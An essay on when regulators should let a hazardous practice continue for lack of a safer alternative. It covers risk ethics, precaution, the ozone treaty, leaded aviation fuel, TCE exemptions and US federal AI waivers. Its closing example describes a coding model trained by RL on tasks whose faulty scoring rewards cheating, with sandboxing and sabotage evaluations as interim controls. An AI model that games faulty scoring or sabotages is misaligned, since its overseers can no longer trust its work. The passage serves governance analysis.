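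The lack of an alternative isn't part of this criterion, but it matters indirectly, because a system that exposes people to avoidable risks could easily work better for them. Showing that a risk is unavoidable removes only that objection. The factory must still show that its neighbours get a fair share of the advantages, perhaps because other towns bear similar risks to make things the neighbours use.

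### The consequentialist view

A consequentialist judges acts by their results. On the version common in risk analysis, the factory should continue because it saves ten people for each one it kills. Consent and the distribution of risk matter only if they change the total harm or benefit, as when people who never agreed to a risk suffer more anxiety.

In Hansson's example of a gas leak, a chemical factory can either send in its only competent repairman, who has a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if he goes in and 10 if he doesn't, so a consequentialist who counts expected deaths would send him. Hansson replies that a rational person may refuse to send him, because doing so could be unfair to him and infringe his rights. More generally, Hansson objects that adding up benefits and harms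 lets a large enough gain for one person justify any harm to another.

The consequentialist can answer that the ten neighbours are individuals too. If anyone could do the job, and the repairman and the neighbours had drawn lots for it in advance, each would have had about a 1 in 11,000 chance of dying under a policy of sending someone in, compared with about 1 in 1,000 under a policy of releasing the gas. Everyone would therefore have had reason to prefer sending someone in. So the objection to sending the repairman seems to depend on how he came to have the job, and it is weaker if he took it freely, knew the danger and was paid well. The lottery therefore supports the consequentialist less than it first appears to, because Hansson's criterion also allows risks within a fair system.

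A stronger consequentialist objection is that the criterion is too indefinite to decide hard cases. A developer could say that its risks belong to the same system as antibiotics and electricity, and that almost everyone is better off within that system. We could block this argument by asking whether a person would be better off if the system left out this particular risk, but that question leads back towards the rule that forbade most driving. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* finds serious practical problems with two other ways to limit the right, setting a threshold of risk and requiring compensation for every infringement. It concludes that the right seems untenable without an adequate account of the threshold.

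Compensation may still be a good compromise when a ban would sacrifice too much benefit. Endörfer argues that requiring it for harms from highly beneficial activities is likely to be immensely important in such compromises. A consequentialist can support it because it makes the factory pay for the harm its fumes cause, and Hansson can support it because it gives the neighbours more of the benefit. Compensation works badly for deaths, and it can't work for a catastrophe that leaves nobody to pay or receive the money.

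Neither view seems right in every case. Total harm should probably count heavily when a regulator makes many similar decisions, because over hundreds of decisions a rule that minimises expected deaths will reliably save lives. But a developer that chooses the risk, receives much of the benefit and makes its own estimate of the total harm has given the strangers it puts at risk little reason to accept the result.

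### When the emergency is one's own fault

A company may lack a safer method because it never tried to develop one. Section 3.02 of the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal statutes, has a rule for people who create the emergency they then rely on. The section generally justifies conduct that people believe necessary to avoid a harm greater than the one the law they break is meant to prevent. According to the textbook *Understanding Criminal Law* (2022), a judge or jury, not the accused, decides which harm is greater.

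The encyclopedia article *Justification* quotes the exception to the necessity defence in subsection (2). Someone who was reckless or negligent in bringing about the situation, or in judging the need to act, loses the defence for any offence that requires only that degree of fault. For example, suppose a man burning leaves carelessly lets the fire spread towards a village, and stops it by burning down a neighbour's barn. Unknown to him, someone is asleep inside and dies. He can still plead necessity if charged with deliberately destroying the barn, but not if charged with negligent homicide, because he negligently let the fire spread.

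American laws differ on this exception. According to Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Choice of evils*, Hawaii adopted it and requires the threatened harm to be imminent. The Delaware provision in PocketLaw's *Justification* is stricter because the emergency must arise "through no fault of the defendant". Hoffheimer reports in *Codifying Necessity* that the federal government and most states have refused to enact any general necessity defence. The Code's rule is therefore more useful here as moral reasoning than as a guide to what an American court would do.

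Under the rule, whether an act is right is a separate question from whether the person doing it is to blame for making it necessary. Burning the barn may have been right once the fire was spreading, even though the man was at fault for the fire. Similarly, the supplier of the boiler firm's model might have known for three years that customers' ratings rewarded confident, dangerous advice, and spent nothing on another training method. If switching the model off now would lead to more accidents, it should stay on for the moment, because customers shouldn't be harmed to punish the supplier for its neglect. But the supplier shouldn't be able to avoid responsibility for the harm by saying it had no other method.

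Whether refusing to fund the research was negligent depends on what the research could have achieved. If research costing £1 million had a 30% chance of preventing £10 million of harm, its expected value was £3 million, and refusing to fund it was negligent. If the chance was only 5%, the expected value was £500,000, and the refusal was reasonable on those figures.

The analogy is imperfect, and only some of the differences favour the developer. The man can't go back and put out his bonfire, but a developer can start funding research today, and its neglect continues until it does. The man was also protecting the village, while a developer may mainly be protecting its revenue. In the developer's favour, it is much less clear how much research a company owes the public than that a fire shouldn't be left unattended. A start-up that adopted the standard training method last year also did little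 to cause the lack of a better one. Finally, a regulator has to decide what happens next, rather than judge a past act as a criminal court does.

### Justification and excuse

A *justification* is a claim that an act was right in the circumstances. An *excuse* concedes that the act was wrong but denies that the person deserves blame. The man who burned the barn to save the village has a justification. Someone who injures a stranger under threat of death from a gunman may have only an excuse, since most of us might have given in too.

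The lack of a safer alternative can partly justify continuing a known risk. If continuing is the best option left, and the people exposed have consented or get a fair share of the benefit, the developer is right to continue. Without those further conditions, the lack of an alternative shows only that the developer has not rejected a better method.

The lack of a safer alternative usually fails as an excuse, because the developer could have stopped. Pressure from competitors makes the choice to continue easier to understand, but a company with lawyers, a board and months to deliberate is under far less duress than someone threatened with a gun. The strongest excuse is an honest mistake. A developer that carefully tested six methods and missed a seventh may not deserve blame for harm the seventh would have prevented, but it loses that excuse once someone tells it about the seventh.

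An excuse also isn't a reason to permit a future act. If a regulator thinks next month's training run would be wrong, it shouldn't allow the run just because nobody would be to blame. Anyone who cites the lack of an alternative to get permission to continue needs a justification rather than an excuse.

Those who impose a risk still have obligations to the people exposed to it, even when they have a good justification. Hansson notes that the right against risk should be overridden in such cases, not cancelled. A polluting factory might therefore owe its neighbours a warning, compensation and a serious search for a cleaner process, even while it is right to keep running.

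### Catastrophic and irreversible harm

Adding up expected harm is most persuasive when decisions repeat and good and bad luck even out. They can't even out after a nuclear war, one of Hansson's examples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a smaller case, a choice between a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies and a 1 in 100,000 chance that 50 people do. The first option has 0.001 expected deaths and the second has 0.0005, so minimising expected deaths requires the second. But choosing the first to avoid the larger disaster isn't obviously unreasonable.

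One alternative is *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It is a poor general rule. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, it would choose an option worth 7 or 6 over one worth 15 or 5, just because 6 is more than 5. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore limits maximin to cases that meet four conditions, which he adapts from John Rawls:

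1. Nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably.
2. The people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options it rejects have unacceptable possible outcomes.
4. The threats are realistic.

Advanced AI plausibly meets the first and third conditions. The fourth requires a credible account of how the catastrophe would happen, and Hopster finds that scholars of precaution all seem to agree on this requirement despite their other disagreements. The second condition is the hardest to meet. A healthy person might give up faster medical progress to avoid a small chance of catastrophe, but someone with a fatal disease may care about little besides that progress. One could reply that some outcomes are so bad that no gain outweighs them, but the patient may see her own death as one of those outcomes.

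Gardiner's rule also requires that the minimum actually be guaranteed. If one developer stops and its rivals don't, the catastrophe is still possible, so the rule fits a limit on all developers better than a decision by one. It fits some narrower practices even better, such as publishing the weights of a model trained on dangerous virology, which can't be undone and offers most users only a small gain over a filtered model.

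Future generations strengthen the case for caution because they can't consent to the risks we impose or leave to avoid them. Catriona McKinnon, writing about climate change, argues that we shouldn't impose conditions on them that we couldn't agree to ourselves. She compares the worst result of taking precautions, wasted money, with the worst result of not taking them, a planet where survival is very difficult.

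With AI, though, stopping might do worse than waste money, since it could mean losing a vaccine that would have ended a pandemic. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein raises a general objection of this kind in "The Paralyzing Principle" (*Regulation*, 2002) and in later work. If a principle requires restrictions whenever there is a possible risk to health, however speculative the evidence, it also forbids restrictions that might harm health. When both training an AI and stopping might harm health, such a principle would require developers to stop and also forbid them to. Weaker versions avoid the contradiction, but Sunstein finds them trivial because they establish only that a lack of proof is no reason for inaction.

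Many defenders of precaution reply that it applies only to severe threats, and that the dangers of acting and not acting are rarely equal. Daniel Steel gives a more exact answer in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. He builds each version of the principle from a harm condition, a knowledge condition and a recommended precaution, then requires the precaution to be proportional. Proportionality requires consistency, which means that the version must not also recommend against the precaution, and efficiency, which means that it must favour less costly precautions over more costly ones.

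A precautionary rule might say that if there is a scientifically plausible way for a training run to kill a million people, the run should be cancelled. Consistency requires applying the same standard to the cancellation. If cancelling could also plausibly kill a million people, the rule fails, and we need a different precaution or a stricter standard of evidence. Running the training in isolation might pass the test. If isolation and cancellation would both prevent the catastrophe, efficiency favours isolation as long as it costs less.

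This answers the charge that precaution must forbid everything, but it leaves open how much evidence makes a threat plausible. If the standard is very low, almost any action could plausibly lead to disaster and the contradictions return, while a very high standard might exclude a real danger until it was too late. Steel's test at least requires the same standard for the risks of continuing and of stopping, so a developer that dismisses a feared AI catastrophe as speculation can't defend continuing by citing an equally speculative catastrophe that its AI might prevent.

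## Time limits and conditions on permission to continue

A regulator that lets a hazardous practice continue still has to decide for how long and on what terms. The terms matter partly because permission can delay the substitute, since a company allowed to keep selling the old product has less reason to finish the new one. The earlier calculation of the losses from stopping left out this delay because it used a fixed arrival date for the substitute.

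### When permission delays the substitute

Suppose a practice yields a net benefit of 4 units a month, and a regulator compares two policies over 36 months. If it permits the practice, the company doesn't hurry and the substitute arrives only at month 36, so the total is 4 × 36, or 144. If it bans the practice now, stopping costs 12 once, and the substitute then yields 9 a month from the month it arrives, *s*. The total is:

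9(36 − *s*) − 12

The ban is much better than permission if it brings the substitute in 6 months (a total of 258) and much worse if the substitute takes 30 months (a total of 42). The break-even point is about 18.7 months.

Under the earlier formula, this practice should always continue because it does more good than harm. That conclusion is wrong here whenever a ban would make the substitute available within about a year and a half. An alternative can remain unavailable for three years mainly because the regulator accepted at the start that none existed.

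The regulator won't know in advance how long a substitute would take to arrive under a ban. If it thinks the substitute would take either 6 or 30 months, the ban is better when the chance of 6 months is above about 47%. A ban can also slow work on the substitute, since a company that loses its main product may have less to spend on research.

A permission with an end date may do better than either policy. Suppose the regulator announces that the practice must stop after month 12. If the company has the substitute ready by then, nobody has to go without, and the total is 264 (12 months at 4 and 24 at 9). If the substitute takes 30 months, the total is 90, which is worse than open-ended permission but better than an immediate ban.

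A deadline works only if the company believes the regulator will enforce it. If the company keeps to its old pace, the substitute will still be two years away at the month-12 deadline. Extending the permission would gain 96 units over the remaining 24 months, while enforcing the deadline would lose 12, unless enforcement made the company hurry. A company that foresees this choice can miss the deadline and expect an extension.

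### How the ozone treaty handled exemptions

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the best-known case of restricting chemicals before substitutes were ready. Roughly as the model predicts, DuPont, the largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), cut back its research on replacements around 1980, when the threat of regulation receded, and resumed it in 1986 as an international agreement became likely.

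The treaty's members still needed a rule for uses that nobody could replace in time. In 1992 they adopted Decision IV/25, which *Section 6(g)* (Estreicher and Fischer, 2023) summarises. A use counts as essential only if it is necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, including cultural and intellectual life. There must also be no technically and economically feasible alternative that is acceptable for health and the environment. The European Commission's essential-use criteria closely follow this wording.

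Under the Montreal Protocol, developed countries stopped producing CFCs for general use in 1996. The main exemption was for asthma inhalers, which used CFCs to propel the drug into the lungs. Governments had to apply for a set quantity for a set year, so each exemption expired unless renewed. From 1996, the treaty's members also asked inhaler companies to show that they were working on alternatives. As inhalers with other propellants reached the market, the exemptions shrank. The United States ended its exemption for albuterol, a common asthma drug, after 2008, and by 2016 the treaty's members had stopped granting exemptions for inhalers.

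Asthma patients could therefore keep using their inhalers, while the inhaler makers' permission to use CFCs remained temporary. This case was easier than most because a few large companies made most CFCs and could expect to profit from selling the replacements. Some of those replacements, the hydrofluorocarbons, turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so the treaty's members had to amend it in 2016 to phase them down too.

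### Leaded aviation fuel

American law gives much more protection to leaded fuel for small aircraft. Many piston-engine planes burn a petrol called 100LL, which contains lead to stop the fuel igniting too early in high-performance engines. Lead harms children's brains, and people who live near small airports breathe some of it. In 2014, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began a programme to find an unleaded fuel suitable for widespread use.

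The National Academies' *Understanding the Transition to Unleaded Aviation Gasoline* (2026) quotes a 2024 law under which an airport that sold leaded fuel in 2022 must keep selling it until the end of 2030, or until it offers an unleaded fuel that meets two conditions. The FAA must have authorised the unleaded fuel for "nearly all piston-engine aircraft and engine models", and the fuel must meet an industry standard or another suitable one. This goes beyond permission, because an airport may not stop selling leaded fuel early even if it wants to.

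#### Whether a certified fuel is available

The FAA has already approved one unleaded fuel, G100UL. In 2022, its maker, General Aviation Modifications Inc. (GAMI), received a supplemental type certificate that lets owners of covered aircraft use the fuel. But *The FAA eyes unleaded options as milestone looms* (Carey, 2025) notes that G100UL lacked a production specification from ASTM, a standards body. Such a specification can matter as much to fuel sellers as FAA approval. Sellers at Centennial Airport in Colorado were reportedly not interested in G100UL because no ASTM standard applied to it, according to *Transitioning to Unleaded Aviation Gasoline* (National Academies, 2026).

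Before the law passed, GAMI's Braly argued that an unleaded fuel could become widely available only if airports could replace leaded fuel with it. AVweb's *New FAA Reauthorization Bill Would Prohibit Removing 100LL From Airports (Corrected)* also reports the reply from the office of Jay Obernolte, the congressman who drafted the wording. His office said that the bill didn't prevent airports from offering unleaded fuel, but that they couldn't stop selling 100LL until there was an unleaded fuel that every aircraft could use.

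The reply is correct about the law but doesn't address Braly's practical point. An airport that must keep selling leaded fuel needs a second set of tanks and pumps to sell unleaded as well, and a source in Inside Climate News' *The Clock Is Ticking on Leaded Aviation Fuel* calls the cost prohibitive for many airports. An airport that can afford only one system must use it for leaded fuel, so it can't sell unleaded. Unleaded fuel then stays rare, which makes it easier to say that no replacement is available.

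The law is one obstacle, but the National Academies report that airports also worry about liability for fuel quality and about what happens when a pilot mixes two makers' unleaded fuels. Those worries are reasonable, since an engine failure in flight can kill people. A faster route to an accepted standard would address them better than a ban on leaded fuel would.

#### What happens in 2030

By May 2026, G100UL was on sale at airports around the country, according to General Aviation News (2026). In July, the FAA (2026) published its final transition plan and said it was testing three unleaded fuels. No fuel has yet spread widely enough to replace 100LL nationally. The first of the plan's four phases, authorising and comparing the fuels, should last until the end of 2027, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness. That leaves three years for airports to gain experience with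 the new fuels and for most of the country to switch, with Alaska to follow.

The 2030 date is also weaker than it sounds, because it ends airports' duty to sell leaded fuel without banning them from selling it. EAGLE, the government-industry initiative managing the change, calls the date "a goal, not a cutoff". California, by contrast, bans sales from January 2031.

Even a soft deadline seems to have had some effect. The head of Swift Fuels, which makes one of the three candidate fuels, told Inside Climate News that the company was responding to the government's instruction to finish by 2030. The company has an obvious reason to say so, but it also has reason to spend money on a new fuel only if it expects a market. That market looks smaller if pilots expect leaded fuel to stay on sale after 2030.

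### A deadline that arrived before the substitute

A deadline can also arrive before the alternative is ready. The EPA set 6 January 2023 as the date for American nuclear power stations to stop using new wire and cable whose insulation contained decaBDE, a flame retardant. Estreicher and Fischer report that the agency then learned that the alternative insulation was still several years from qualifying with the nuclear regulator. In April 2023, the EPA's chemicals office asked its enforcement office to let the use continue while the agency wrote a rule to extend the date.

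More pressure on the cable makers might not have helped, because much of the remaining time was for qualification. A power station's operator needs to know that the insulation will survive decades of heat and radiation, and a company can't speed up the testing much by hiring more people. Before setting a date, a regulator should ask which steps remain and who controls them. A deadline is likely to speed up the slowest step if the applicant controls it, but if another regulator does, the two regulators need to agree on the date.

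The decaBDE case also shows the harm of having no procedure for a missed deadline. Asking an enforcement office not to enforce the deadline keeps the power station running, but it doesn't by itself require the operator to protect anyone or explain the delay, as a formal extension could.

### Exemptions under American chemicals law

The EPA has such a procedure in section 6(g) of the Toxic Substances Control Act. It lets the agency exempt a use from a ban on any of three grounds, which Estreicher and Fischer set out:

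1. The use is critical or essential, and no technically and economically feasible safer alternative is available.
2. Compliance would significantly disrupt the national economy, national security or critical infrastructure.
3. The use provides a substantial benefit to health, the environment or public safety compared with reasonably available alternatives.

Only the first ground depends on the lack of an alternative. The second concerns the consequences of stopping, and the third can apply even when there are alternatives. An applicant can therefore get an exemption without proving that nothing else works.

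The agency must publish its analysis of why the exemption is needed, set a time limit, and attach the conditions necessary to protect health and the environment. It can renew the exemption later. Estreicher and Fischer, who advise companies on these applications, remind companies that they "can always seek an extension". This is sound legal advice, but it shows why a company might not treat the end date as final.

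An end date on permission to continue a known risk means the applicant must justify continuing, rather than critics having to justify stopping. A substitution plan lets the regulator check before that date whether work on a safer alternative is on schedule, and interim protection reduces the harm in the meantime. Reporting shows whether the harm is worse than expected. These conditions work better if the person who judges the results doesn't benefit from the permission.

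#### The trichloroethylene rule

In December 2024, the EPA used the law to ban trichloroethylene (TCE), a solvent for degreasing metal that can cause cancer. Most uses were to end within a year, but the agency exempted eight under section 6(g). eCFR's *§ 751.325 Exemptions* gives the end dates:

| Exempted use | Ends in December |
|---|---|
| Cleaning rocket engines for federal agencies | 2031 |
| Degreasing essential aerospace parts and narrow medical tubing | 2031 |
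| Certain work on military vessels | 2034 |
| Emergencies at NASA | 2034 |
| Making specialty microporous plastic sheets | 2039 |
| Making separators for lead-acid batteries | 2044 |
| Essential laboratory work | 2074 |
| Disposing of TCE from contaminated water during clean-ups | 2074 |

The 50-year exemptions are defensible despite their length. A laboratory that measures TCE in groundwater needs a little TCE to calibrate its instruments, and no other chemical can replace it. The water is already contaminated, so somebody has to dispose of the TCE in it. The 20 years for battery separators are harder to justify as an incentive, because many managers will retire before the deadline and are unlikely to hurry to meet it.

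Some of the conditions are well designed. Only factories that already used TCE before 18 February 2025 may use it for separators or plastic sheets, so no new factory can come to depend on it. NASA may use it in an emergency only when no feasible safer alternative is available, and must explain its choice to the EPA within 15 working days. NASA therefore has to argue separately for each emergency, with checkable facts, that it had no such alternative.

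All the exemptions require records, and nearly all require a workplace programme that limits workers' exposure. None of the listed conditions requires a substitution plan, so a battery company could meet every condition for 20 years, until 2044, without testing another solvent.

#### Permission without the conditions

So far, the exempted companies haven't had to meet even the existing conditions. Several sued, and a notice in the Federal Register (2026) gives the history. Between March 2025 and February 2026, the EPA postponed the conditions five times, for two or three months each time. On 11 February 2026, a federal appeals court dismissed the companies' requests to suspend the conditions because the dispute wasn't ready for a decision. It also lifted its own partial pause. The EPA signed the fifth postponement the next day. In May, it postponed the conditions again, this time until the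 lawsuits end. The EPA also plans to revise the rule, and Bloomberg Law's *Unions Drop Lawsuit Over Solvent Rule to Focus on EPA’s Revision* (2026) reports that two labour organisations dropped their own challenge to focus on the revision.

The companies' complaint has some force. They say that to meet the interim limit of 0.2 parts per million, workers would need protective equipment that they can't feasibly wear all day, so the companies might have to close. This comes from the EPA's summary of the complaint, quoted by AIHA (2025), an association of workplace-health specialists. If the companies are right, the condition effectively bans what the exemption was meant to allow.

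But that argument supports setting a limit the companies can meet, such as the lowest exposure any similar factory has achieved. It doesn't justify having no new limit while the case continues. The companies have kept the benefit of the exemption while their workers have gone without the protection that was supposed to come with it. Similarly, after the European court's chromium ruling, companies could carry on without the old permission's conditions.

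The EPA had tried to prevent this by requiring companies to comply with all the conditions to be eligible for an exemption, but it then postponed the conditions and left the uses permitted. To avoid this, a regulator could include a simpler, weaker exposure limit in the permission that applies automatically if a court or the regulator suspends the main one.

### Waivers for the US government's own AI

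The nearest equivalent for AI is memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025 to govern the American government's own use of AI. It applies extra rules to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency using such a system must test it before deployment, assess its effects, monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight, and offer the people affected a way to appeal where appropriate. An agency that wasn't following these practices by 3 April 2026 had to safely stop using the system.

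Stopping is therefore the default, unless the agency's Chief AI Officer waives a requirement. The officer must find in writing, after assessing the risks of the particular system, that meeting the requirement would do one of two things:

1. Increase risks to safety or rights overall.
2. Create an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations.

Neither ground directly addresses whether the agency could do the work without AI. A careful officer would consider this, since a requirement can hardly impede critical operations much if a staffed office could take over while the agency complies, but the memorandum doesn't require it. The mandatory impact assessment does compare the AI's benefits with the agency's existing processes, though an officer may waive that assessment too.

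The other conditions are fairly good on reporting but weaker on timing. The officer must report each waiver to the budget office within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary of the waiver and the reasons for it. The officer must certify every year that the waiver is still valid, may revoke it at any time, and can't delegate the decision to someone more junior. But the conditions don't set a final date or require a plan to end the waiver, so an agency could renew it indefinitely.

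The officer who decides when a risky system may skip a safeguard also has to promote the use of AI in the agency. The annual certification would be a better check if an inspector general or another agency did it.

#### What agencies have done

Few waivers are public. After the April 2026 deadline, FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found that most agencies didn't mention waivers. It described only one waiver in use. The Department of Energy had waived independent review of a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons from past work. The department may not have needed the waiver, because it classified the tool as not high-impact.

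Some agencies stopped using systems that did not meet the requirements. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued all such uses, and the Department of Veterans Affairs took four systems out of deployment. Other agencies reclassified systems instead. The Department of Energy decided that two Copilot assistants at Oak Ridge National Laboratory were no longer high-impact, which exempted them from the requirements.

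That decision may well be right, since an office assistant is rarely the main basis for a decision about anyone's rights. The health department's classifications are more worrying. The department listed only two of nearly 450 systems as high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'*. It had removed the label from a system that analyses data about the parents or guardians of children separated from their families. FedScoop couldn't establish whether the department had misclassified anything.

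In August, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) advised that AI used to help evaluate job applicants probably isn't high-impact in common cases, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). OPM's *Use of artificial intelligence in the federal hiring process* still requires the safeguards or a waiver for hiring systems that are high-impact.

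The low number of waivers is therefore poor evidence that agencies are meeting the requirements. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a count based on OMB data, lists 445 high-impact systems and finds no answer about most safeguards for roughly 70% of them. A blank doesn't necessarily mean the agency skipped the safeguard, because OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires only fully deployed systems to report on safeguards, and many of the 445 aren't deployed. But the blanks make it hard for an outsider to tell a system that complies from one that should have either a waiver or an end date.

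Agencies will tend to choose whichever way out of the requirements takes the least work. A waiver must be recertified every year, whereas a system that loses the high-impact label stays outside the scheme until someone reconsiders it. The budget office could reduce the temptation to remove the label by having someone outside the agency check a sample of the reclassified systems.

### A checklist for temporary permission

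Anyone deciding whether to let a hazardous practice continue for a while could ask:

1. Which part of the practice could stop today?
2. What would the applicant do if the answer were no?
3. What protects people in the meantime, and does the permission end if that protection does?
4. When does the practice stop if nobody renews the permission?
5. What progress can an outsider check before then?
6. Who hears about failures, and how soon?
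7. Does the person deciding gain if the practice continues?

Suppose a developer trains a coding model by RL on 10,000 practice tasks, and the automatic scoring on 3,000 of them has faults that reward cheating. The developer says that no other method produces a model that codes as well and asks a regulator for six months to continue. Five engineers will together repair the scoring on 500 tasks a month, so the repairs should take the full six months.

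The regulator asks which tasks the developer could drop now. Tests on a smaller model suggest that 1,800 of the faulty tasks add nothing to what a model learns from the 7,000 sound ones. The developer should remove those 1,800 immediately, which leaves 1,200 to repair and cuts the work to about two and a half months.

Next, the regulator asks what the developer would do if it refused. The developer admits it would move ten more engineers from another product. At the same rate per person, 15 engineers would repair 1,200 tasks in less than a month. New people work more slowly at first, so two months is a more realistic estimate. The developer needed six months partly because of how it had chosen to staff the work, so the regulator grants two months.

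During those two months, the developer must use the changed training instructions that reduced wider misbehaviour in Anthropic's experiments. It must keep the model off the live internet and may not release it until outside evaluators have tested it for sabotage. If the developer suspends any of these protections, it must stop training on the faulty tasks the same day. By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic currently promise to restrict internet access until the safeguards are good enough.

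The training software will reject every unrepaired task after the two months, so nobody has to decide to enforce the deadline. The engineers must repair 500 tasks by the end of the first month, and an outside evaluator will pick 50 of them and try to cheat on each. The developer must report each week how often the model cheated, and must report within 24 hours if the model affects anything outside the training environment.

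The regulator has no stake in the model's release. If the developer decided this internally, the head of the training team shouldn't make the decision, because a refusal could delay her own product.

If 100 tasks are still faulty when the permission expires, the developer may apply again, but only for those 100. It must explain why its estimate was wrong and show what the model learns from those tasks that it doesn't learn from the other 8,100.
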